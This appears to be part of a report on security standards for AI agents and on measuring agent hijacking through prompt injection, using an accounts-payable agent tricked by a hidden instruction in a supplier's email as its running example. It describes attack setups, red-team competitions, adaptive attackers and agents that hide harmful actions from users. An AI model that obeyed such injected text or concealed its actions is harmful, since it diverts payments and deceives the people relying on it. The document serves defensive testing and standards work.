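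As a result, NIST's documents use both "AI" and "SI". The renamed overlay project builds on AI 100-2e2025 and other documents with "AI" in their numbers. The November draft of the taxonomy refers to "SI systems" in its abstract, but the keywords on its web page still include "artificial intelligence". In November NIST published the findings of its May workshop as a report on "SI" incidents. The centre behind much of this work has changed its name twice since the 2025 taxonomy came out, from the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI and then to CAISSI.

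Searching has become harder because sources use different terms. In October two trade sites reported on the same federal practices a day apart. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) used the government's term, while *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) kept the familiar one. A search for only one phrase may miss half the coverage, or the document itself. The abbreviation "SI" is especially ambiguous at NIST, the US authority on measurement, because it also stands for the International System of Units. Searching for the full phrase returns material on superintelligence in its usual sense of machines far more capable than people. Document numbers and the names of attacks are better search terms, since "prompt injection" and "adversarial machine learning" have not changed.

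Citing is simpler, provided that contracts keep each document's title as published. A contract should also state that "AI agent" and "SI agent" mean the same thing for its purposes. This is useful even in contracts between private companies. According to Hendrix, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have adopted the new term, so it may also appear in vendors' documents.

Internationally, the change is mostly a nuisance. The order binds the US executive branch, not ANSI or the other members of SC 42, who would have to vote a new term into an ISO/IEC standard. American officials will presumably use the new term in their proposals while negotiating over texts that use the old one. The greater risk is that a foreign buyer takes "super intelligence" literally and wrongly sets aside "SI" guidance, assuming it applies only to far more advanced systems. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’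 means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The October definition of an SI agent sets no minimum level of intelligence, and the manufacturer's invoice agent meets it.

### Is existing security vocabulary enough?

Hale (2026), in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*, argues that companies can do without new labels and need only reframe what they already know, giving agents their own identities, controls and accountability. There are good reasons for this view. Fraudsters were sending finance departments false changes of bank details long before anyone had an AI agent. "Least privilege", the rule that a user or program should have no more access than its work requires, applies to the invoice agent without change. CAISI describes agent hijacking as the latest form of an old problem.

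The replies to NIST's request for information mostly support extending existing terms. The Technology Policy Institute found a consensus that SP 800-63, NIST's guidance on digital identity, is the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Ericsson suggested treating agents as "new insiders", an idea borrowed from employee security. FDD argued that existing frameworks do not fully address the dangers, because an attacker can now target the agent as well as the systems around it.

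Ordinary incident forms use terms that do not fit the attack through the supplier's email. A form might have fields for the compromised account, the malware involved and the software flaw to patch. The manufacturer could leave all three blank, since the agent used its own valid credentials and the host worked as designed. Calling the attack "fraud" would be accurate, but the security team would not learn from that word that the same hidden line could work again. If the report called it "injection" without explanation, the team might try the fix for SQL injection, which does not work here.

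A new term is worth adopting when it changes what somebody does next. Separate terms for a payment caused by injected text and one the agent made unprompted are useful, because the team must find the text in the first case and examine the agent in the second. Choosing between "agent hijacking" and "goal hijack" mostly doesn't change what the team does. The manufacturer could keep "payment fraud" as the heading in its incident register and add fields for the text that influenced the agent, who wrote it, how it reached the agent, whether the agent acted on it and whether anything remained in memory. With those details recorded, it could later translate a case into any of the vocabularies.

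## Which security controls do the standards ask for?

NIST, OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) all offer safeguards for AI systems, but at different levels of detail. Some texts list *risks*, things that could go wrong, such as an attacker redirecting the agent's work. Others describe *outcomes* that the organisation should achieve by whatever means it chooses, such as limiting access to what each user needs. The most specific texts set *requirements*, which someone can check to see whether they have been met. A vendor's claim to "align with" one of these documents could refer to any of the three.

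### From catalogue to overlay

SP 800-53, NIST's control catalogue, contains roughly a thousand controls and control enhancements (optional additions that strengthen a control), grouped into twenty families, including access control (AC) and audit and accountability (AU). No system needs all of them, so a companion volume, SP 800-53B, sets out three control baselines, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. These baselines include many controls that have little to do with agents and omit some that agents need.

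NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and supplemental guidance that results from tailoring a baseline. Overlay writers first select the baseline that fits the possible harm. They then tailor it by removing controls that do not apply, adding ones it lacks, and filling in blanks. NIST leaves blanks in many controls, for example for a time limit or a list of roles, because it cannot know the right value for every organisation. Finally, the writers add guidance on what each control means for the technology the overlay covers.

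The accounts-payable agent illustrates how this works for one access control and one audit control. The tailored wording is not NIST's text.

The access control is AC-6, least privilege. It covers both users and the processes that act for them, so the catalogue needs no new control for an agent. AC-6 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one, so an overlay that started from the low baseline would have to add it. Tailoring then specifies the access the agent needs for its work. The agent may read the accounts mailbox, the invoices and the supplier records, and it may schedule a payment to an account already on a supplier's record. It may not create a supplier, change bank details or approve its own payments. The added guidance would explain that a hidden line in an email can cause the agent to use any of its permissions against the company, so the company should consider what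 a hostile supplier could do with each one. The guidance would also tell the company to enforce the limits in the payment tool and the accounting system, because an injected instruction may override limits that exist only as instructions to the model.

The audit control, AU-3, requires each audit record to show what happened, when and where, what caused it, how it ended and who or what was involved. All three baselines include AU-3, and for an ordinary payment system it is enough to trace most errors. After the attack through the supplier's email, however, such a record would show only that the agent used its own identity to schedule a payment that the system accepted. An enhancement, AU-3(1), has a blank for additional information, which the tailored version could fill with the clerk's original request, every email and document that the agent read during the task, the exact values it sent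 to the payment tool, the version of the model, and any approval. The guidance would add that the company should keep each email in its original form, since white text on a white background disappears from a printout or a screenshot. It might also warn that these records will contain confidential correspondence and need protection.

The access control would prevent the diverted payment. The audit control would help only afterwards, by letting the finance department find every other payment that the same email influenced. Another manufacturer could tailor both controls differently, perhaps by letting its agent change bank details for small suppliers, and still truthfully report that it uses SP 800-53. A published overlay would settle more of these choices for everyone who adopts it.

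### The state of the overlay project

NIST (2025) released a concept paper for a series of AI overlays on 14 August 2025. The project, now called COSIS, has five proposed use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and controls for AI developers. The accounts-payable agent would come under the single-agent overlay. If the manufacturer followed David C's privilege rule and split reading and paying between two agents, it would need the multi-agent overlay instead.

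NIST has not released a text for either. On 2 December 2026, the only overlay document on the project's page was an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST had posted on 8 January as a discussion draft for a workshop. Comments intended to influence the initial public draft were due by 13 February, but the page still had no such draft. The outline is of limited use for agents because a predictive model that forecasts late invoices, for example, has no tools and cannot make payments.

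Until NIST publishes an overlay for AI agents, US federal agencies have to tailor SP 800-53 to their agents on their own. A private company can do the same, but its contracts should cite individual controls and its own tailored wording, because a clause requiring compliance with "the NIST overlay for AI agents" would refer to a document that does not exist yet.

### Texts that name risks

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which OWASP (2025) published on 9 December 2025 with help from more than 100 experts, names risks. Its entries are:

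1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

A company can use the list to find what it has overlooked. A finance department that has thought hard about hostile emails may never have asked who maintains the MCP server through which its agent reaches the bank (entry 4), or whether a clerk would believe the agent's reassuring summary of a false invoice (entry 9). The entries also include suggested mitigations. LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI evaluations, counts 41 of them as controls, including four against goal hijack. The mitigations are only advice, though, and OWASP describes the list as a starting point.

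Vendors like to cite such lists, but a citation doesn't show how well a product works. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, for instance, describes the company's monitoring product as helping to detect and prevent tool misuse and privilege abuse. The product may well help, but the list sets no minimum performance, so a product that stopped one attempt in ten could be described the same way as one that stopped nearly all of them.

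### Texts that describe outcomes

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies already use, groups security outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) proposes three priorities for each outcome, one for securing AI systems, one for using AI for defence, and one for resisting attackers who use AI. Priorities range from 1, the most urgent, to 3.

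Under one of the outcomes, PR.AA-05, the organisation should define permissions in a policy, enforce and review them, and apply least privilege and separation of duties (the rule that no one person should control every step of a sensitive process). Megas and colleagues give this outcome priority 1 for securing AI systems. They advise companies to treat AI systems separately from other entities on the network and to grant agents only the permissions that their role needs. For implementation, they cite SP 800-53 controls by number, including AC-6. A security manager can therefore use the profile to decide what to fund first and where in the catalogue to look, but still has to decide whether the accounts-payable agent's role includes changing bank details.

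For many other outcomes, such as assessing critical suppliers and verifying the identities that systems present to one another, the draft's only advice on securing AI systems is that standard cybersecurity practices apply. This supports Hale's view that companies can largely reframe what they already know. Change management is an exception. Megas and colleagues warn that even a small change to an AI system can introduce risks that nobody can predict without making the change and testing the result. An update to the model behind the accounts-payable agent may therefore need new tests, even if the vendor calls the update minor.

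The profile, NIST IR 8596, is at an early stage. The December 2025 version is an "initial preliminary draft", which comes before the initial public draft. Comments on it closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions on it in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

### Texts that state requirements

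OWASP also publishes the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS). Version 1.0, the stable version as of December 2026, contains 191 requirements in twelve chapters, including one on agents and one on MCP. OWASP says its Top 10 lists raise awareness of risks, while AISVS supplies the detailed controls against them. Every requirement is meant to be something a developer or auditor can verify.

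Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 for high-assurance settings such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most systems in production, and an agent that pays suppliers clearly needs at least that. According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the chapter on agents covers human approval for high-impact actions, tool isolation, runtime authorisation and a kill switch. The MCP chapter includes checking tool output for injected instructions before the model reads it. Beard works for LRQA, which sells assurance services and so has an interest in standards that companies pay someone to verify.

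OWASP's example of a requirement is v1.0-C9.4.3, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A tester can check this by comparing the schedule with the date the company last replaced the agent's credentials. But a company that replaced them every ten years would also meet the requirement. It leaves the most important value, the interval, blank, much as SP 800-53 does, so a customer that cares about the interval has to write it into the contract. The contract should also include the "v1.0", because identifiers may change between versions. OWASP has locked the released text but is already preparing version 1.01.

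The CSA's AI Controls Matrix is harder to classify. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 "control objectives" in 18 domains, four more objectives than before. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) distinguishes control catalogues like the matrix from risk frameworks like NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which leave the security of data centres or encryption keys to other documents. However, some of the matrix's objectives are closer to outcomes than to requirements. For example, the entire text of AIS-11 is "Establish security boundaries for agents." Nobody could test this as written, because it does not specify the boundaries.

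The Cloud Security Alliance's accompanying *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) breaks AIS-11 into seven steps for auditing companies whose platforms connect models, tools and data. The auditor checks, for example, that each agent has its own limited access tokens, that the platform restricts how often an agent can call a tool, and that each agent runs in an isolated environment. In another step, the auditor simulates a misbehaving agent to test whether the provider can freeze or disable it, but the guidelines set no time limit for stopping the agent. Most of the other steps consist of reading policies and inspecting configurations, and the CSA expects auditors to use professional judgement, so two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same platform.

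The matrix also assigns responsibility by role. The manufacturer would count as an "AI customer", a role with its own CSA guidelines, and the vendor of its agent would be responsible for other parts of the same objective. This matters for the accounts-payable agent because the vendor can build an approval step, but only the manufacturer can decide who approves.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it states | What it contains on agents |
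|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 overlays (COSIS) | Concept paper, August 2025; outline for predictive AI, January 2026 | Requirements, some with blanks | Two planned use cases, no text yet |
| OWASP *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* | Final, December 2025 | Risks, with suggested mitigations | The whole document |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Initial preliminary draft, December 2025 | Outcomes, with priorities | Advice under some outcomes |
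| OWASP AISVS | Version 1.0, stable | Checkable requirements at three levels | One chapter on agents and one on MCP |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Version 1.1, June 2026 | Control objectives, with steps for auditors | AIS-11 and parts of other objectives |

### One safeguard at three levels

Suppose the finance department wants a person to approve every change to a supplier's bank details. The table shows that safeguard at each level, in wording written for this example.

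| Level | Wording for accounts payable | What an assessor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A hidden instruction in an email makes the agent replace a supplier's bank details with an attacker's. | Ask whether the company has considered it |
| Outcome | Only authorised people change suppliers' bank details, and nobody approves their own change. | Judge from policies, permissions and records whether this is so |
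| Requirement | The accounting system rejects a change to a supplier's bank account unless a finance employee other than the requester has approved that supplier and that exact account number within the past 24 hours. Each approval works once. | Attempt forbidden changes and see whether the system rejects them |

The requirement borrows from *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a draft of the AISVS chapter on agents. The draft requires the agent's host to block financial transfers and other irreversible actions until a person has approved them. The approver must see the complete details, including the recipient and the amount. The approval must be cryptographically tied to those details, expire after a set time and work only once. The draft places the basic approval step at level 1 and all the other conditions at level 2. An agent that met only level 1 could therefore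 treat a clerk's approval of one account number as permission to use another. OWASP changed the numbering before it released version 1.0, so a contract should take its wording from the released text.

To test the requirement, a tester would set up a copy of the accounting system with an invented supplier and make six attempts:

1. Request a change of bank details through the agent's credentials, with no approval.
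2. Obtain approval for one account number and submit a different one.
3. Use the agent's credentials to approve the agent's own request.
4. Submit an approved change 25 hours after the approval.
5. Submit a properly approved change.
6. Change the details again with the approval from the fifth attempt.

The system should accept the fifth change and reject the others. Without the fifth change, a broken system that rejected everything would pass.

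No comparable procedure exists for the risk. It describes something that could happen to any company, careful or careless, because anybody can send such an email. A successful attack would confirm that the risk is real, but a failed attack would not show that it had gone away. Testers do stage attacks based on OWASP's list, but before they can report a pass or a fail, they have to decide what the system should have done, which means writing a requirement.

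The outcome can at least turn out to be false, and an experienced auditor can form a sound opinion about it, but it doesn't settle what counts as meeting it. The agent's own account might count as "authorised" because somebody in the IT department authorised it. One auditor might accept a yearly review of permissions, while another would want to see every change from the past month. The requirement prevents most of these disagreements by fixing which system must act, on what request, under which conditions and with what result. Any tester would have to record a failure if even one forbidden change went through.

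This requirement is also easier to test because it applies to the accounting system and not to the model. The tester can submit the forbidden changes directly, without persuading the model to request them. The result should be the same on every run, even after a model update, as long as nobody changes the accounting system or its permissions. Testing a requirement that the agent ignore hidden instructions would take many different emails and repeated runs, and somebody would have to decide how many failures were acceptable.

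A requirement still has to take effect each time the agent acts. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, separate assessment from enforcement for this reason. A threat model can record that a workflow is open to tool misuse, but the software that runs the agent has to allow each call, refuse it or send it to a person. The software they built for company agents allows a call only if it meets every condition, including those on the user's role, the agent's list of tools, the sensitivity of the data and any required approval. An agent's restrictions still apply when it passes work to another agent.

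In Tripathi and colleagues' evaluation, the software intervened in 94.8% of the events that violated a policy, while the agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. They measured the software against their own policy model, so the first figure shows how consistently it applied its rules, but the rules could still have been wrong. That rate would be respectable for a filter that looks for suspicious emails, but it would be a failure for changes to bank details, because about one forbidden change in twenty would go through.

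Passing all six attempts would still leave the manufacturer vulnerable to the supplier's email. If the payment tool also accepts one-off payments to an account number printed on an invoice, the attacker does not need to change the supplier's record. A second requirement should cover such payments. The agent might also repeat the email's claim that the supplier has moved to a new bank, and a busy clerk might approve the change based on that summary. This is the ninth risk on OWASP's list, and a better approval screen would only partly address it. The company could reduce the risk further by requiring the clerk to phone the supplier on a number already on file, and an auditor could check the records of those calls.

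## How is an agent's resistance to attack measured?

The model behind an accounts-payable agent may ignore an instruction hidden in a supplier's email one day and follow the same instruction the next. Testers therefore run many attacks and report how often they succeed. This rate depends on both the agent and how hard the testers tried.

### A hijacking test, step by step

Many tests of agent hijacking follow the pattern of AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings (an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging application Slack and a bank), each with its own data and tools. A test of the accounts-payable agent on this pattern would have six steps:

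1. The tester builds a copy of the agent's surroundings, with an invented mailbox, invented invoices and a payment tool that records payments without moving any money.
2. The tester gives the agent its user task, which is to pay the invoices due this week.
3. The tester plants an instruction somewhere an outsider could write, here in the body of one supplier's email.
4. The tester defines the injection task exactly, as a payment to one particular account that belongs to no supplier.
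5. The agent works until it finishes or stops.
6. A program compares the recorded payments with those the clerk asked for and the one the attacker wanted.

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) explains that the checking program usually reads the state of the simulated environment or the agent's tool calls. Some benchmarks add a second LLM as a judge for goals that a program cannot check, such as whether the agent misled the clerk about what it had paid.

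Even an automatic check requires a decision about what counts as a successful attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent calls the right tool with every number exactly right, so a payment to the attacker's account that was one dollar short would count as a failed attack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a private benchmark, HijackEval, that also checks whether the agent partly completed the attacker's task.

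Some testers save time by starting in the middle of a task. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the testing company Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of agents at work and replayed each one on the new model from the point where the attack appears. The report warns that a model may behave unexpectedly when it continues another model's work. It also calls for caution in comparing models, because the automated attacker had trained against Claude models.

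### Attack success and task success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. It needs a second figure beside it, because an agent that stopped work at the first odd email would have an ASR of zero and be no use to the finance department. Task success under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user task correctly. Suppose a tester runs the accounts-payable agent 100 times with a hostile email in the mailbox:

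| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Paid every invoice correctly | 78 |
| Left an invoice unpaid, but sent the attacker nothing | 12 |
| Paid the attacker's account | 10 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is 10%, and task success under attack is 78%. If the agent pays everything correctly in 95 of 100 runs without a hostile email, the emails caused about 17 more runs per 100 to fail, and the ASR accounts for only 10 of them.

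The second figure is not always available. *AgentCanary* (2026) omits it for scenarios that give the agent too little information to do the legitimate work. Other tests combine the two figures. *SIR* (2026) counts a run as a "joint success" when the agent completes both the attacker's goal and the user's task. This is a sensible measure of stealth, since a clerk who finds all the work done has little reason to look further. For the supplier's email it would be misleading, because the agent cannot both divert an invoice and pay it correctly. The joint success rate in the table is therefore zero, although the company lost money in one run out of ten.

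Sources also divide by different totals when they calculate ASR. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a reported ASR is often the share of *goals* that attackers reached, however many attempts each goal took. If testers make 50 attempts at each of 20 goals and reach ten goals once each, they could report an ASR of 1% (of attempts) or 50% (of goals). The paper deals mainly with jailbreaks of chat models, but the same arithmetic applies to agents.

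An unreliable judge adds error to the measured attack success rate (ASR). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. Because it overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, it reports rates of 60% and 46%. When the true ASR is low, false alarms matter most. If the true ASR is 1% and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the harmless runs, the reported rate is about 3%.

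An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreaks written in less common languages. The success rate was 96% when a program checked only that the answer contained no phrases of refusal, but 2.7% when an LLM judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Testers can avoid most of this problem when they can check a ledger to see whether the agent made a payment.

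### NIST's experiments of early 2025

On 17 January 2025, CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) published hijacking experiments that remain the clearest demonstration of how much an attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attacker. The agents ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. It was one of the most resistant models in AgentDojo's own tests.

AgentDojo, a shared framework, left out some of the attacks that a company would worry about most. The staff first spent several days fixing its bugs and adding injection tasks for three missing risks: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out a user's data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent frequently followed the malicious instructions in all three kinds of task.

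The staff then joined testers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace setting and measured them on the rest, so that an attack could not score well merely because it suited the tasks its writers had seen. The strongest stock attack succeeded against this model 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

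The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they were not designed for, so an attacker may not need to know much about the manufacturer's accounting system. A buyer who had seen only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the risk, even though the test was sound.

Averaging over attacks with different goals can also hide how much they differ in success rate and harm. Across five injection tasks the mean success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded much more often than others, and the possible harm ranged from an innocuous email to the theft and deletion of a user's files. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately. For the accounts-payable agent, a single figure that averaged "adds a word to its summary" with "pays the wrong account" would be of little use to a finance director.

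Finally, the staff tried each of the five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. AgentDojo normally counts a single attempt, which is appropriate when the attacker has only one chance, but someone who sends invoices by email can usually send another.

These percentages are out of date because, according to Kurakin and colleagues, fixed attacks like those in AgentDojo had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025.

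### Two public competitions

Red-teaming competitions bring in many more attackers than an agency can employ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-month contest against agents built on 22 models. Participants made 1.8 million attacks and caused more than 60,000 policy violations, a success rate of about 3%. The organisers then built a benchmark from a selection of these attacks, which succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested. The contest's success rate is lower because it also counts the attacks left out of the benchmark.

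*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a second contest run by Gray Swan, with prizes of $40,000. It covered 13 models and 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a graphical interface. In one scenario, participants had to trick an assistant checking for urgent email into marking a contract deadline as read. Participants found at least one successful attack against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

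The published counts of this contest differ but are consistent. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants. Dziemian and colleagues report 271,588 attempts by 464 participants after removing duplicates, and round the number of attempts to 272,000 in their summary. Their introduction gives "240K+", also a lower bound. CAISI helped analyze the same data, so its page does not independently confirm the counts.

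An attack's success rate depends on what is counted. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Of their 67,634 submissions, 8,648 succeeded, which is 13% of submissions but only 3% of attempts. The rate can also be calculated by scenario. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

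In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that did not reveal it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. A manufacturer whose agent had paid the wrong account would also want to know the 16% figure, because disclosing the payment does not recover the money.

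Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for single-step attacks of this kind, because participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause. The organisers also asked for vendors' additional filters to be turned off. However, each attack normally ran only once per model, and successful attacks often failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. Participants chose their own targets, so some models faced more skilled attackers than others. Anthropic, whose model did best, had proposed the competition, but participants could not see which model they were attacking.

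In later tests of the collected attacks, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test set that reuses mainly attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

A buyer also cannot compare the two contests to see whether agents have improved. Both had overall attack success rates of about 3%, but they used different models, scenarios and definitions of success.

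### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each hostile email has a 2% chance of diverting a payment, and the outcome of one attempt does not affect the next. The chance that 50 emails all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. In general, the probability of at least one success in *K* independent attempts, each with success rate *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

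| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 78% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 99.8% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The top and bottom rows use the extremes from the 2026 competition as illustrations only. Even an agent that resists 99.5% of attacks would probably fail at least once in 300 independent attempts.

A tester who finds no successful attack in 300 independent attempts can rule out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no success would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts.

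Conventions for calculating this limit also differ slightly. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) applies a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval to attacks on processors. With this method, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 1.2% if all 300 attacks fail. For a report on 85 recordings, like Gray Swan's, a success rate of about 3.5% would still be possible even if no attack succeeded.

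Real attempts are seldom independent. If every attempt in CAISI's five tasks had had a 57% chance of success, a series of 25 attempts would almost always have included at least one success. The actual figure was 80% because the tasks differed, and repetition helps an attack that works half the time but not one that never works. When the chances vary like this, using the average rate in the formula exaggerates the effect of trying again.

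Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. Three hundred runs might cover only ten emails, each tested 30 times. The results would give a good estimate for those ten emails but little evidence about others. If the agent keeps its memory between runs, an early attack may also affect later ones, so the tester should reset the memory before each run.

Attackers who learn from their failures break the assumption more dangerously, because their chances of success rise as they go. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, therefore treats a sequence of adapted attacks as one trial with a fixed budget. In a real company, the defenders learn too. The manufacturer might block a sender after the third suspicious email, so a long run of attempts from one address would be unrealistic. But a patient attacker could use other addresses, so blocking senders is not a reliable limit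 on the number of attempts.

### Attackers that adapt

Several results from autumn 2026 show that testing the strongest models against a fixed list of attacks now reveals little about their resistance. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, first with the original attack and then with an attacker that could revise it, for up to 64 attempts in total. Four of the models illustrate the result.

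| Model | Original attack succeeded | Attack succeeded within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.00% | 93.55% |

A buyer who looked only at the original attacks would choose GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2 over Sonnet 5, even though both are weaker.

The second column combines two effects, because the attacker could both make more attempts and adapt. The formula for independent attempts helps to separate them. At a success rate of 0.49% per attempt, sending the same attack to GPT-5.5 64 times would succeed on at most about 27% of tasks, so most of the rise to 65% must come from adaptation. For Sonnet 5, at 2.05% per attempt, repetition alone could in principle reach 73%. That is more than the adapted attacks achieved, so it is unclear from these figures how much adaptation added.

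Chouldechova and colleagues recommend testing plain repetition for this reason. When they sent each unaltered harmful request to an older chat model 50 times, with its randomness set high, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. That was a higher success rate than many elaborate jailbreaks had achieved in a published comparison.

Attack success also depends on the attacker's goal. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41% of tasks when they only had to change its answer, but on 8% when they had to change something in an application. Diverting a payment requires the second kind of attack, so the overall rate of 31% would overstate this risk for the manufacturer if its agent behaved like the browsing agents in the test.

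Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models against AI attackers of increasing ability in 100 scenarios and reported the share in which the target withstood every attempt. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the three weaker attackers in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, the share fell to 87%, and to 66% when the attacker could use its full budget of 320 attempts. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted the weakest attacker in 79% of scenarios and the strongest in 31%.

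A model's score can fall from one year to the next because better attackers have become available, even if the model has not changed. The exact percentages do not transfer to a company's agent, because the researchers switched off the defences outside the model, which would probably have stopped some attacks. They also gave the attackers harmless goals, such as recording a false blood pressure reading, and a model might be more suspicious of a payment to an unknown account.

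CAISI, NIST's centre, has changed its own tests accordingly. For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, CAISI used one set of scenarios to select the best of 31 public attacks for each model, attacker task and route. It then measured the selected attacks on another set. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also had an automated system search for new attacks and counted its attempts. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one attacker task and one route, so it supports at most a rough ranking.

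The comparison was also uneven because the closed models had their developers' safeguards switched on, whereas CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and notes that the developer's service might give different results. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the next version, GLM-5.3, withstood the strongest attacker in only 1% of scenarios. The two results do not contradict each other, since the versions and the tests differ, but the fact that public attacks never hijacked such a model would be a poor reason to let it make payments.

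An adaptive attacker can still miss a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis argue that an attack success rate (ASR) measures how often a target breaks but not in how many different ways, and that an attacker that finds one good trick may keep using it. They propose also reporting coverage, the share of known techniques that worked at least once. In results they cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one particular technique, which the general attacker had evidently not fully used. Coverage depends on an agreed list of techniques, and theirs is a recent academic proposal with 34 entries.

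Buyers need these tests even if they choose the most capable model. *INFUSE* (2026), which ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models, found that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust. A year earlier, Zou and colleagues had found almost no correlation between capability and robustness.

### What a testing baseline has to fix

No standard yet exists for running and reporting hijacking tests. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The draft covers agents as well as language models, and includes practices for everything from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results, but it deals only with automated benchmarks. A best-practice document from the international measurement network NAAIMES (2026) explicitly excludes red-team testing and the evaluation of agents.

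NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), numbered NIST AI 200-2, is another initial public draft, and comments on it closed on 6 October. It describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments of AI systems, including agents. This is useful to a company with an unusual agent, but two companies that follow the method may get results that can't be compared. NIST has also drafted an outline of a text on AI testing that it plans to give to a standards organisation. NIST AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluation, is more immediately useful because the kind of statistical model it describes can account for tasks of unequal difficulty, although NIST illustrates it with benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, not with attacks. In early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's releases contained no test standard for hijacking, and IEEE's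 benchmark project, P3777, had not yet produced a standard.

The best testing baseline for agents would probably standardise the attacker's resources and leave the wording of the attacks open. Using the same attacks in every test makes results comparable, but vendors will soon train their models to resist exactly those attacks. If attackers instead adapt to each agent, every vendor faces a different test.

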